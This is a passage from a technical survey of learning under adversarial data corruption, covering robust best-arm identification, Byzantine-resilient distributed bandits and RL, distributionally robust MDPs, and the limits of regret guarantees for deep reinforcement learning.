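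Some faster algorithms for clean data don't carry over to contaminated data. They may drop the best arm early, provided a nearly equally good one survives, and they shrink the permitted loss every round to keep the total small. Under contamination, each such replacement can lose another 2U, which does not shrink from round to round.

### Comparing means

Comparing medians can fail to show which arm is best. If 40 per cent of visitors click on one ad and 10 per cent on another, both medians are zero. Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination*, keep the usual definition of the best arm as the one with the highest mean. They assume that genuine rewards are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as under a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

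Their estimator is a trimmed mean, which discards a share of an arm's highest and lowest samples and averages the rest. The remaining bias is of order σε√ln(1/ε), and no estimator can achieve a smaller order for all sub-Gaussian rewards. With ε = 0.05 this is 0.087σ before constants, compared with 0.066σ for the median of Gaussian rewards. The median has the smaller bias there because a Gaussian's mean and median are equal, while the trimmed mean's bound must also hold for skewed distributions.

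The published guarantee is flawed because its trimmed mean discards only a share ε/2 of the samples at each end, which is too little if all the false values are high. Suppose 100 of 1,000 samples are false and each shows a reward of a million. Trimming 50 samples at each end leaves 50 false ones, so the average is above 55,000 even if the genuine rewards are close to zero. Discarding slightly more than ε at each end solves this problem but removes more genuine data.

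Mukherjee and colleagues use the trimmed mean in an elimination algorithm and in a second algorithm that concentrates on the two arms that are hardest to separate:

1. The learner first samples every arm a minimum number of times.
2. It finds the arm with the highest trimmed mean and the rival whose confidence interval overlaps most with that arm's interval.
3. It samples whichever of the two has the wider interval, and repeats the comparison.
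4. It stops when the intervals no longer overlap. To avoid settling on a wrong arm, it also keeps returning to arms that it has rarely sampled.

The number of samples per arm is of order σ² ln(1/δ)/(effective gap)², which is optimal up to a constant when the gaps are small. However, the first step requires at least 8 ln(1/δ)/ε² samples per arm, and this minimum grows as contamination becomes rarer. For δ = 0.01, it is about 14,700 samples per arm with 5 per cent contamination and 37 million with 0.1 per cent. The learner can shorten this step by entering a larger value of ε, but must then allow for more bias.

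In tests on simulated rewards, cartoon caption ratings and drug data, this second algorithm needed the fewest samples, but only with narrower confidence intervals than the theory supports. With the intervals from the proof, elimination did better. The guarantees cover only an oblivious adversary.

Robust estimators also help keep regret low. HuberUCB, the algorithm from *Bandits Corrupted by Nature*, replaces UCB's averages with Huber's estimator, which limits the influence of outliers. CRIMED, by Agrawal and colleagues, exactly attains the lower bound on regret in the long run for Gaussian rewards with known variance.

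### A fixed number of rounds

Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2020), in *Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking*, study the fixed-budget version with a weak adversary and a total corruption C∞ that the learner does not know. They start from sequential halving, a standard algorithm for clean data that divides the run into equal phases and drops the worse half of the arms after each one. With ten ads and a million visitors, there are four phases of 250,000 visitors, and each ad is shown 25,000 times in the first phase.

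Sequential halving follows a fixed schedule, so the adversary knows when each ad will appear. Suppose the best ad has a click rate of 50 per cent and the others 40 per cent. If the adversary erases 2,750 of the best ad's clicks in the first phase, that ad's recorded rate falls to 39 per cent and the learner almost certainly drops it.

The new algorithm, PSS, makes the schedule random:

1. In each round, the learner draws one of the remaining arms, all with equal probability.
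2. At the end of the phase, it divides each arm's total reward by the number of plays it expected the arm to get.
3. It keeps the better half of the arms and discards the phase's data.

To have the same effect, the adversary now has to corrupt the best ad in all 250,000 rounds of the phase, which takes ten times as much corruption. With a budget of 2,750 clicks, it can lower the ad's recorded rate only to about 48.9 per cent.

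With M phases, the gap of the arm that PSS returns is at most 8M·C∞/T, except with a probability that falls exponentially with T. For a million visitors and C∞ = 1,000, this bound is 0.032, so when it holds, PSS returns the best ad if every other ad has a gap of 0.1. But the bound on the failure probability is very loose: it exceeds 1 in this example and falls below 1 per cent only after about 7.4 million rounds.

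The learner can also use fewer phases and drop more arms after each one. With a single phase, PSS plays all arms at random throughout, which raises the corruption it can tolerate per round by a factor of M but wastes rounds on clearly inferior arms. Suppose the second-best of a thousand ads is 1 percentage point behind the best, and all the others are 10 points behind. According to the bounds of Zhong and colleagues, a single phase then tolerates ten times as much corruption per round as repeated halving, but needs ten times as many rounds.

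### The corruption per round that makes identification impossible

Zhong and colleagues prove that identification fails if C∞/T exceeds about 2Δ, where Δ is the gap between the two best arms. In the ten-ad example, this threshold is 0.2, but their guarantee for PSS with halving holds only if C∞/T is below 0.003.

The true threshold is at most Δ/2, or 0.05 in the example. The adversary takes 5 per cent of the rounds, chosen from those in which the best ad would get a click and the second-best would not, and swaps the two results. Each swap changes two rewards but counts as one unit of C∞. Both ads then have a recorded rate of 45 per cent, and the learner can't tell which is better, so under one of the two orderings it is wrong at least half the time. The limit is the same for the malicious adversary, which can hide a gap of 2ε.

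A result about arbitrary rewards shows that Δ/2 is also enough. *Best of both worlds* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2018) studies how to find the arm with the highest total reward, including any corruption, when an adversary fixes all rewards in advance. A learner that plays arms uniformly at random and estimates their totals picks a wrong arm with probability at most K·exp(−3Tg²/(28K)), where g is the per-round gap between the two highest totals.

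Corruption can change each arm's total by at most C∞, so the arm with the highest clean total still has the highest total after corruption as long as C∞/T is below Δ/2. For the ten ads and C∞/T = 0.025, the remaining gap g is at least about 0.05, and the failure bound falls below 1 per cent after about 258,000 rounds. If the adversary fixes its changes in advance, the threshold is therefore exactly Δ/2, and uniform random play attains it.

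Uniform play is a slow way to find the best arm when rewards are clean and most arms are clearly inferior. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that no learner can always match the best rates for both random and arbitrary rewards. Their construction uses an arm that looks hopeless at first:

1. In the first half of a million rounds, ad A has a click rate of 50 per cent and ad J has either 9 or 11 per cent.
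2. In the second half, A gets no clicks and J earns a reward of 0.4 in every round.
3. A's total is about 250,000. J's total is about 245,000 if its first rate was 9 per cent and 255,000 if it was 11 per cent.

A learner that is efficient on random rewards shows J only a few hundred times in the first half, which is too few to tell 9 per cent from 11. More data from the second half does not help, because J's rewards there are the same in both cases. To be safe, the learner has to keep sampling arms that appear worse, which slows it down when rewards are random. The paper's algorithm needs no tuning and achieves the best possible compromise up to logarithmic factors.

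No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to have improved the sample complexities for contaminated arms or the fixed-budget bounds for PSS. Recent progress has mostly concerned regret, where Hu and Chen removed the factor K. For medians, the upper and lower bounds still differ by a logarithmic factor in the number of arms. For means, the problem remains open against prescient and malicious adversaries.

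## Distributed learning with malicious participants

Websites that run the same ten ads can learn faster by pooling their click data, but a single dishonest site can then mislead all the others. In the standard model, M agents face the same bandit or MDP. Each agent plays in every round and reports its data or estimates to a central server, which sends back instructions. A fraction α < 1/2 of the agents may report anything, and the server doesn't know which ones. Researchers call these agents Byzantine, after a 1982 paper by Lamport and others about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. The regret bounds cover only the honest agents.

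No corruption budget C limits Byzantine agents. If a fraction α = 0.1 of a hundred agents is Byzantine, they can falsify ten million rewards by any amount over a million rounds. Mitra, Adibi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents* that a lone learner with a fixed share of false rewards can suffer regret proportional to the number of rounds T. A team can avoid this because the honest agents supply clean data in every round. An honest agent can also ignore the others and run an ordinary bandit algorithm on its own rewards, so the question is how much pooling data still reduces regret when some agents are Byzantine.

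### Combining reports from five sites

Suppose five sites each show ads A and B 400 times. The true click rates are 50 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B, and site 5 reports false results.

| | Ad A (%) | Ad B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of sites 1 to 4 | 48, 49, 51, 52 | 38, 39, 41, 42 |
| Report of site 5 | 0 | 100 |
| Mean of all five | 40.0 | 52.0 |
| Median | 49.0 | 41.0 |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest | 49.3 | 40.7 |
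| Filter: mean of the reports within 5 points of the median | 50.0 | 40.0 |

Of the four methods, only the mean ranks the ads in the wrong order. If site 5 instead reports a less extreme false value of 45 per cent for ad A, the value passes the filter but lowers the filtered mean by only one point.

As long as liars are a minority, the median stays within the range of the honest reports. That range narrows as the sites collect data. An honest report is typically off by about 2.5 percentage points after 400 showings, and by only 0.25 after 40,000. The liars' influence therefore shrinks with more data, while the bias from a fixed share of false samples in every arm does not.

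The median's error has two parts, a bias caused by the malicious agents and random error in the honest reports. Suppose 100 agents send reports, and 10 of them are malicious and report huge values. If the honest reports are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the malicious agents move the median to about the 56th percentile of the honest reports, an error of 0.14s. Chance adds an error of about 0.13s. The bias grows with the fraction α of malicious agents, while the random error shrinks like 1/√M, where M is the number of agents.

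### Lies at random

Dubey and Pentland (2020), in *Private and Byzantine-Proof Cooperative Decision-Making*, consider a milder kind of Byzantine agent, which replaces each reward it reports with probability ε by a draw from a fixed, unknown distribution. The agents have no server and pass messages to their neighbours in a network. Each agent runs UCB on all the rewards it has received, but uses a trimmed mean instead of the average and adds an extra σ√ε to the confidence radius, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards.

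If every agent's messages reach all the others, the regret of the whole group is of order

Σₐ σ² ln T / (Δ(a) − 2σ√ε)²,

plus a term that doesn't grow with T. The logarithmic term covers all M agents together, so each agent's share falls like 1/M. Without contamination, no team can improve on this dependence on M and T.

Contamination reduces the gap the learners observe. For a gap Δ of 0.1 and σ = 0.5, an ε of 0.001 roughly doubles the bound, and an ε of 0.01 makes it infinite. The theorem's stated condition, ε < Δ/(2σ), allows values up to 0.1 here, but the formula makes sense only for ε below (Δ/(2σ))².

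Dubey and Pentland prove no lower bound for contaminated messages. They cite a result that no estimator has a smaller bias than σ√ε in general, but it applies to rewards assumed only to have finite variance. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a receiver could clip every report to that range. Contamination would then move an average by at most ε, which is 0.001 instead of 0.016 in the example.

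*Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) also studies networks without a server but allows a stronger attack, in which a Byzantine agent may send conflicting values to different neighbours. Qiu, Zhang and Cesa-Bianchi (2026) show in *Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits* that, even when all agents are honest, slow communication in a network without a server adds regret of order ρ^(−1/4)·√T, where ρ is small for poorly connected networks.

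### Linear bandits with a server

Mitra and colleagues allow arbitrary lies. Their algorithm, RCLB, is a phased elimination for M agents with a server:

1. The server computes a near-optimal design over the surviving arms and splits the plays equally among the agents.
2. Each honest agent makes its plays, estimates the weights θ* by regression on its own rewards, and sends the estimate to the server.
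3. For each arm, the server works out the reward that each agent's estimate predicts, and takes the median of the M predictions.
4. The server drops every arm whose median trails the highest by more than a margin proportional to 1 + α√M.

Each agent makes only 1/M of the plays, so its estimate is √M times noisier than a pooled one. Malicious agents can shift the median by about α times that noise, which is why the margin includes α√M. Mitra and colleagues explain that combining the agents' weight vectors into one robust estimate first, instead of taking the median separately for each arm, can raise the regret by a factor of √d.

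With high probability, each honest agent has regret of order (α + 1/√M)·√(dT), up to logarithmic factors, compared with √(dT) for an agent working alone. The table gives the bound for d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, where the value for a lone agent is 3,160.

| Agents | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 630 | 950 | 1,420 |
| 100 | 320 | 630 | 1,110 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 350 | 820 |

Collaboration pays in every column. Once there are more than about √M liars, however, additional agents help little unless the share of liars falls.

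Mitra and colleagues prove a lower bound of order α√T that holds for any number of agents, so a floor of this kind is unavoidable. After T rounds, the average of an honest agent's rewards from an arm has a standard deviation of about 1/√T. Moving the arm's mean by α/√T changes the distribution of these averages so little that a fraction α of malicious agents can hide the change with false reports. The server then receives data with the same distribution whichever of two arms is better, so it cannot learn which one to choose. Choosing an arm that is worse by α/√T for T rounds gives regret of order α√T.

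The proof covers only policies that give all agents the same arm in each round, as all the paper's algorithms do. It uses two arms, so it leaves open whether the factor √d in the upper bound is necessary. The hard case also has a gap of only 0.0001 for α = 0.1 and a million rounds. Nobody has worked out how much harm malicious agents can do when the gaps are larger.

In simulations with 50 arms and five features, a tenth of the agents lowered high rewards by 5 and raised low ones by 5. A version of the algorithm that used means instead of medians had linear regret, while RCLB's regret stayed sublinear. RCLB also withstood a second attack, in which the malicious agents chose their reports so that the average of all estimates was exactly −θ*, which makes the worst arm look best.

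The regret bound stays the same if the available actions change from round to round, as long as all agents see the same ones. For generalized linear models, the 1/√M term in the bound becomes √(d/M), because the server has to estimate the whole weight vector. RCLB needs to know α, but its agents contact the server only about ln(MT) times.

### Agents with different visitors

Jadbabaie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Linear Bandits*, study agents that each serve their own visitors and so have different actions to choose from. Each period, every agent sends the server two summaries of its data, a matrix that records which features it has explored and a vector of rewards multiplied by features. The server takes the geometric median of each kind of summary, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. It broadcasts the results, and the agents use them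 to run OFUL.

The algorithm works for any α below 1/2 and does not need α as an input. It communicates on a fixed schedule, about √T times in total, because a Byzantine agent that could request communication would do so in every round. Total regret is of order d·M·T^(3/4), or d·T^(3/4) per agent. For ten features and a million rounds, that is about 316,000 per agent, compared with 10,000 for an agent running OFUL alone.

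An agent that is always honest therefore gains nothing from this guarantee. It benefits agents that an adversary attacks in only some rounds, whose regret in the other rounds also counts. Jadbabaie and colleagues prove that without communication, total regret can be of order αMT. An agent that is never attacked can achieve d√T regret by itself, so this loss must come from the agents under intermittent attack.

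If the server knows that α is small, it can get a lower regret bound by averaging within groups first. With 300 agents, three of them malicious, it forms nine random groups of about 33. The malicious agents can corrupt at most three of the nine group averages, and the geometric median of the nine tolerates that. The dependence on T becomes α^(1/4)·T^(3/4) + √T, which for α = 0.01 and a million rounds is 11,000 instead of 31,600. This version also adds noise to keep the agents' messages private, which raises the factor d to d^1.5.

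The only known lower bound, d√(MT) in total regret, is for honest agents and doesn't depend on α. Jadbabaie and colleagues leave open whether T^(3/4) is necessary.

### Reinforcement learning from gradients and values

Hospitals that want to learn a treatment policy together may not be allowed to share patient records. In *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021) have agents share gradients instead. The server sends each agent a parameterized policy, and the agent tries it in its own copy of the MDP. The agent then reports the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the reward fastest.

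The server filters these gradients before averaging them. The paper assumes that the gradient estimated from any single trajectory is within a known distance σ of the true one, so any two honest reports are at most 2σ apart. Since most agents are honest, the server can look for gradients close to most of the others and discard reports far from them. It averages the rest, takes several small steps using a few trajectories of its own, and starts the next round.

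The guarantee concerns the number of trajectories needed to reach a nearly stationary policy, one where the squared length of the gradient is at most some tolerance τ. For a lone agent this number is of order τ^(−5/3). In a team of M, each agent needs about

(M^(−2/3) + α^(4/3)) · τ^(−5/3).

For a hundred agents and α = 0.1, both terms in the brackets are 0.046, so each agent needs about a tenth of the trajectories it would need alone. The two terms are equal when α = 1/√M, which is also where the malicious agents' contribution begins to dominate the regret of RCLB.

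This result is weaker than a regret bound. Small changes to a stationary policy bring no improvement, but the policy may still be far from the best one. The result also does not account for the rewards collected during learning. The method depends on an honest server that can sample trajectories itself. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan and Fan, 2024) removes the server and needs only assumptions that are standard for policy gradient methods without faulty agents.

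Methods that estimate values must combine estimates based on different amounts of data. One agent may have visited a state ten times and another a thousand, and a plain median would weight their estimates equally. *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents two algorithms that combine agents' reports with a shared subroutine, Weighted-Clique. Byzan-UCBVI is an optimistic algorithm in which the server assigns exploration to M agents. Byzan-PEVI is a pessimistic algorithm for data that M agents have logged. Its setting differs from offline learning with a single contaminated dataset because the server knows which records came from the same agent.

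### Does sharing data multiply corruption?

All the agents may also be honest while an adversary corrupts the rewards they observe. Ghaffari and colleagues study this case for ordinary arms. In *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits*, Shi (2026) argues that the harm then depends on what the agents tell each other. The adversary is strong, and its budget C covers the whole team. Each reward may be a list of several quantities, such as speed and reliability, which a fixed rule combines into one score. Shi compares three ways of sharing:

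- Agents broadcast every reward, and each agent adds all of them to its own records.
- Agents broadcast how often they have played each arm and the sum of its rewards, and everyone works from the same totals.
- Agents broadcast only the name of an arm they recommend.

According to Shi, team regret is of order √(KMT) + M·C when agents share raw rewards, because a false reward enters the records of all M agents, and √(KMT) + C under the other two protocols. With 20 agents and C = 1,000, the corruption term is 20,000 under raw sharing and 1,000 under the other two. In Shi's simulations with 5 to 20 agents, regret under raw sharing rose with corruption at a rate roughly proportional to M.

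The factor M is doubtful. An agent that holds every raw reward can add them up to get exactly the totals that the second protocol uses. Each false reward is counted once, so it shifts the agent's averages by the same amount under both protocols. The extra factor comes from the analysis, which makes the confidence intervals M times wider under raw sharing. These wider intervals may also explain the simulation results.

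Shi's proof of a matching lower bound also has a gap, since its adversary may need to spend up to MC/8, which is more than its budget when M is above 8. Agents could multiply the corruption by counting the same false reward several times, for example when neighbours keep passing it on. In Dubey and Pentland's protocol, agents forward a message only the first time they receive it.

The term C in the other two bounds is also too small. The proof's confidence intervals depend on how much corruption each arm receives, which no learner would know. A strong adversary can force a loss of order KC on a single agent that knows only the total corruption.

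Shi's proposal for heavy corruption is better supported. The team can verify a limited number of rewards, which the adversary then can't corrupt. An agent that recommends an arm attaches a certificate, which is a confidence interval computed only from verified rewards, and the others adopt the arm once its interval lies above all the rest. For ten ads with gaps of 0.1, 20 agents and a million rounds, the team needs about 195,000 verified rewards to make the intervals narrow enough, or 1 per cent of the 20 million rewards it collects. After that, all the agents play the best arm, even if every unverified reward is false.

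## Distributionally robust MDPs compared with adversarial corruption

Corruption-robust algorithms are designed to perform well in the environment that generated their data, even if some of the data is false. Distributionally robust methods use genuine data and guard against changes in the environment between training and deployment. For example, a shop may train its policy on a simulator whose visitors behave differently from real ones.

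### Planning for the worst model in a set

A distributionally robust MDP has the usual states, actions and rewards but many possible transition models. The planner starts from a nominal model P⁰, which it usually estimates from data, and surrounds it with an uncertainty set U, often all models within a distance σ of P⁰. The worst-case value of a policy π is

V^{π,U}(s) = min over P in U of V^{π,P}(s),

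where V^{π,P}(s) is the value of π when the transitions follow P. The planner looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value, as if an adversary would see the policy and then pick the most harmful model in U.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea to a 1973 paper. The modern theory comes from Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) and from Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, which became a journal article in 2005. Its main result is the robust Bellman equation,

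V_h(s) = max over a of [ r_h(s, a) + min over P in U_h(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V_{h+1}(s′) ],

which differs from the ordinary Bellman equation only in the inner minimum. If U contains all distributions within total variation distance σ of the nominal one, this minimum is easy to find. The adversary takes a probability of σ away from the best next states and gives it to the worst one.

### Rectangularity

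The robust Bellman equation finds the worst transition for each state and action separately, so the adversary's choice for one state and action at one time must not limit its choices for other states and actions or at later times. Iyengar calls this property rectangularity.

Wiesemann and others (2013) studied a looser condition, s-rectangularity, where the adversary still chooses separately for each state but its choices for different actions in that state may be linked. Suppose a page can show one of two links, and the adversary breaks exactly one of them. A site that always shows the same link may get no visitors through, while one that picks a link at random for each visitor gets about half of them through. If the adversary could choose separately for each action, it could break both links, and randomising would not help. Under s-rectangularity, randomising helps for the same reason as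 against a weak adversary in a bandit.

Grand-Clément uses a similar example to show that the best policy may need memory. One of two actions leads to a reward of 1 every second step, and the adversary chooses once which action it is. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy without memory guarantees an expected discounted return of 2.37. A policy that picks its first action by coin flip, observes whether it works and then always uses the working action guarantees 4.29.

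Most robust MDP models rule out this gain by assuming that U is convex, meaning that it contains all mixtures of its members. The adversary can then choose a model in which each action works half the time, so memory doesn't help. When U is closed, convex and s-rectangular, some memoryless policy is optimal. A standard robust policy therefore doesn't learn from what happens after deployment, whereas a learner such as BARBAR keeps testing its earlier conclusions.

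Without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case value of a given policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément adapts a proof in which the adversary tries to keep the system away from the only rewarding state. The adversary can keep it away for the longest possible time exactly when a network has a tour that visits every node once, and deciding whether such a tour exists is known to be hard. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, give another hardness proof and note that rectangular models are known for being too cautious.

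### A safe ad and a risky link

In the three-page shop from the section on MDPs, an ad on the landing page pays 0.5, while links lead through the product page to the checkout, which pays 1. In the nominal model every visitor follows the links, so showing both earns 1 per visit. A robust planner with a total variation radius of σ assumes that a share σ of visitors may leave at each link:

1. On the product page, the link is worth 1 − σ in the worst case, and the ad there is worth 0.3.
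2. On the landing page, the link is worth (1 − σ)², and the ad is worth 0.5.

With σ = 0.2, the landing-page link has a worst-case value of 0.64, so the planner shows the links. With σ = 0.3, that value falls to 0.49 and the planner chooses the ad, giving up half of the nominal reward to raise the worst case by 0.01. It would make the same choice with the exact nominal model, so the choice is not caused by false data or a lack of data.

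Rectangularity makes the planner more cautious here because it allows both links to lose 30 per cent of their visitors at once. If only one link could lose visitors, the links would be worth at least 0.7 and the planner would keep them, but that uncertainty set is not rectangular. A robust policy can also lose little performance in the nominal MDP. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (2022) describes two nearly identical MDPs in which a policy that is almost optimal in the nominal one is optimal in the other.

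A corruption-robust learner in the same shop works towards the nominal optimum. An adversary with a limited budget can delay this, but the learner eventually shows both links to nearly all visitors. The table gives the reward from a million visits if the shop then keeps this policy unchanged and visitors become less willing to follow links.

| Visitors who follow each link | Both links (corruption-robust) | Landing-page ad (distributionally robust, σ = 0.3) |
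|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| 80 per cent | 640,000 | 500,000 |
| 70 per cent | 490,000 | 500,000 |
| 50 per cent | 250,000 | 500,000 |

The guarantees for corrupted learning do not cover the loss in the last row. If the shop kept learning, the change would count as corruption in every visit, and the guarantees would be vacuous.

The distributionally robust planner is not protected against falsified data. Suppose only 40 per cent of visitors really follow the product-page link, but an adversary alters the data so that everyone seems to. A planner with σ = 0.2 still values the landing-page link at 0.64 and chooses it over the ad. It earns 0.4 per visit instead of 0.5, because its uncertainty set is built around the falsified model and doesn't contain the true one.

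### What each kind of robustness promises

| | Distributionally robust MDP | Corruption-robust learning |
|---|---|---|
| What is uncertain | The transitions at deployment | Part of the training record |
| When the adversary acts | After the planner has chosen its policy | During learning, or on a finished dataset |
| What limits the adversary | The uncertainty set, for example a radius σ | A total C or a share ε of the data |
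| What the learner's policy is compared with | The policy with the highest worst-case value | The best policy in the uncorrupted MDP |
| What more data does | Improves the estimate of P⁰ but leaves σ as it is | Removes the effect of a fixed C per round, but not that of a fixed ε |

*ORVIT* (2025), which presents an online algorithm for distributionally robust MDPs, describes distributional robustness and adversarial corruption as fundamentally different problems that are not directly comparable. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, classifies robust Bellman updates as changes to the learning objective or algorithm, and down-weighting corrupted samples as a change to the training data.

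More data shrinks the uncertainty set if the planner builds it as a confidence region. Iyengar proposed such sets to guard against errors in estimating the transitions from historical data. Whenever the set contains the true model, the resulting policy's true value is at least its computed worst case, so a 95 per cent confidence region gives a guarantee that holds with 95 per cent confidence. With enough data, the region shrinks towards the true model and the policy is no longer conservative. A radius that allows for changes after training has to stay fixed however much data there is.

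### How much data robustness requires

*The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a robust policy takes more data to learn than an ordinary one. The learner can sample a next state for any state and action from a simulator of the nominal model, P⁰. It estimates P⁰ from the observed frequencies and applies the robust Bellman equation repeatedly until the values converge. The goal is a policy whose worst-case value is within τ of the best possible.

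For an ordinary MDP with discount factor γ, the number of samples this takes is of order SA/((1 − γ)³τ²). With a total variation set of radius σ, it is of order

SA / ((1 − γ)² · max{1 − γ, σ} · τ²).

Shi and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, up to logarithmic factors. Under total variation, learning a robust policy therefore never takes more data than learning an ordinary one, and it takes less once σ exceeds 1 − γ.

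The adversary can send the agent from any state to the worst state with probability σ at every step. The current state therefore matters less for future rewards, and the values of two states differ by at most about 1/σ, compared with 1/(1 − γ) in an ordinary MDP. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the largest possible difference falls from 100 to about 2, so the learner can tolerate larger errors in its estimates of the transitions.

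Sets based on the χ² divergence, which is the sum of P⁰(s′)(1 − P(s′)/P⁰(s′))² over next states s′, behave differently. Shi and colleagues show that SA(1 + σ)/((1 − γ)⁴τ²) samples suffice, and prove a lower bound that depends on σ in a more complicated way. The next table gives the number of samples per state–action pair for γ = 0.99 and τ = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. By comparison, an ordinary MDP needs 1,000,000.

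| Radius σ | Total variation | χ², lower bound | χ², upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 960,000 | 101 million |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 6.8 million | 110 million |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 9.9 million | 150 million |
| 1 | not covered | 6.3 million | 200 million |
| 10 | not covered | 68,000 | 1.1 billion |

The same σ means different things for the two distances, so the rows do not compare equal amounts of protection. For σ near 1, the two χ² bounds agree up to a constant, and a robust policy takes about 1/(1 − γ) times as much data to learn as an ordinary one. At σ = 10, the bounds are too far apart to show whether a robust policy takes more or less data to learn than an ordinary one. The lower bound again exceeds the amount of data needed for an ordinary policy once σ is above about 1/(1 − γ)³, which is a million here.

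A χ² set cannot add outcomes that never occur in the nominal model. In the shop, where every visitor follows the links, the set contains only the nominal model, however large σ is, and the planner shows both links. But a χ² set can make rare outcomes much more likely. If one visitor in 10,000 leaves, a radius of 1 allows about one in 100 to leave. The worst-case probability grows roughly like the square root of the nominal one, which magnifies small errors in estimating a rare event, by about fifty times in this example. The learner therefore needs roughly 2,500 times as many samples to estimate the worst-case probability as accurately as the nominal one.

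A learner without a simulator also has to explore, and it may rarely reach the states to which a changed environment would send it. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) studies this case, including a version that replaces the radius with a penalty. The adversary can shift the transitions by any amount but incurs a penalty of β for each unit of total variation. In a test with five states and three steps, the non-robust baseline uses β = 10,000. No shift benefits the adversary at that penalty, so the learner ends up with essentially the best policy for the training environment. In the shop, where losing a visitor lowers the total reward by at most 1, any β of at least 1 has the same effect.

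### Contaminated transitions as a ball of models

A distributionally robust planner can also protect against corrupted data. If an adversary replaces a share ε of the next states recorded for some state and action, the recorded frequencies move by at most ε in total variation. Apart from sampling error, the true transition probabilities therefore lie in a total variation ball of radius ε around the recorded ones, and a robust planner that uses this ball as its uncertainty set is protected against the false records. A χ² ball around the recorded frequencies could exclude the true probabilities, because the adversary may have deleted every record of some outcome.

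If the adversary can corrupt a share ε of the whole dataset, it can put all its false records on one state–action pair, so a pair that makes up a share ν of the data needs a ball of radius ε/ν. In the earlier dataset of two ads, ε was 0.01 and ad A had 2 per cent of the records. If we treat a click as a transition to a page with reward 1, the radii are 0.5 for A and about 0.01 for B. The robust planner then finds the same worst cases as the offline learner that knows ε, and also chooses B. With H steps, a radius of ε/ν lowers an estimated value by at most about Hε/ν, which is the size of the bonus that Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues use. Pessimism in offline learning is therefore a form of robust planning in which rarely recorded pairs get larger uncertainty sets.

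Under a total budget C, the radius after N visits to a state-action pair is at most about C/N, so it shrinks to zero for every pair the learner keeps visiting. Optimistic online learners instead judge an action by the most favourable model in the ball. Iyengar notes that the robust Bellman equation still holds for this optimistic value if a maximum replaces the inner minimum.

The two kinds of learner also lose reward in different ways. In the regret bound of Ye, He, Gu and Zhang, the corruption term grows at most logarithmically with the number of episodes. They prove that for linear MDPs with d features, this term must be at least of order HdC. A distributionally robust policy gives up reward in every episode of the nominal MDP. In the shop with σ = 0.3, it loses 0.5 per visit for as long as visitors behave as they did in training.

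### False records and a changed world

A planner can prepare for both problems by adding the two radii. If the record is within ε of the true training model and the deployed model is within σ of it, the deployed model is within σ + ε of the record. The larger radius can make the planner too cautious. In the shop, the planner keeps the links when it allows only for σ = 0.2. Adding ε = 0.1 lowers their worst-case value to 0.49, so the planner chooses the ad and gives up half of the nominal reward, even if every record was genuine.

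In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) treat the two problems together for supervised learning. An adversary corrupts a share ε of the training data, and the later data may come from any distribution within a given Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For generalized linear models, their efficient algorithm estimates the worst-case loss to within order √ε, which is 0.1 before constants when ε is 0.01. They present this as the first rigorous guarantee with an efficient algorithm for both problems, but it does not cover sequential decisions.

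In preference learning for language models, researchers have used uncertainty sets to handle both changes in user preferences and false labels in the training data. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses them to prepare for users whose preferences differ from those in the training data. It cites an earlier method that uses distributional robustness against false preference labels but has no theoretical guarantee.

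*On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies learning from corrupted data in performative reinforcement learning, where the environment reacts to the policy in use, as when shoppers learn to ignore a site's ads. The learner repeatedly deploys a policy, collects data and retrains, while an adversary may falsify the rewards and next states, but not the states and actions, in a share ε of the records. The environment changes in response to the learner's own policy, whereas in a distributionally robust MDP an adversary picks the new model from a set.

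## Why the guarantees seldom protect deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to represent a policy or its estimated values. A developer who trains a robot or a language model this way might claim that a regret bound protects the training from falsified data. The claim depends on four premises:

1. At the amount of corruption the developer fears, the bound is smaller than the largest possible loss.
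2. The theorem covers the learner that the developer uses.
3. The theorem covers the attack.
4. A policy with low regret does no serious harm.

### When the bound exceeds the largest possible loss

Suppose a learner with d = 100 features takes T = 1,000,000 steps, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a strong adversary completely falsifies the reward in 1 per cent of the steps. Then the total corruption C is 10,000, and the corruption term dC is 1,000,000, which equals T. Regret can never exceed T, so the bound guarantees nothing. More data does not help if the adversary still corrupts 1 per cent of it, because dC and T grow at the same rate.

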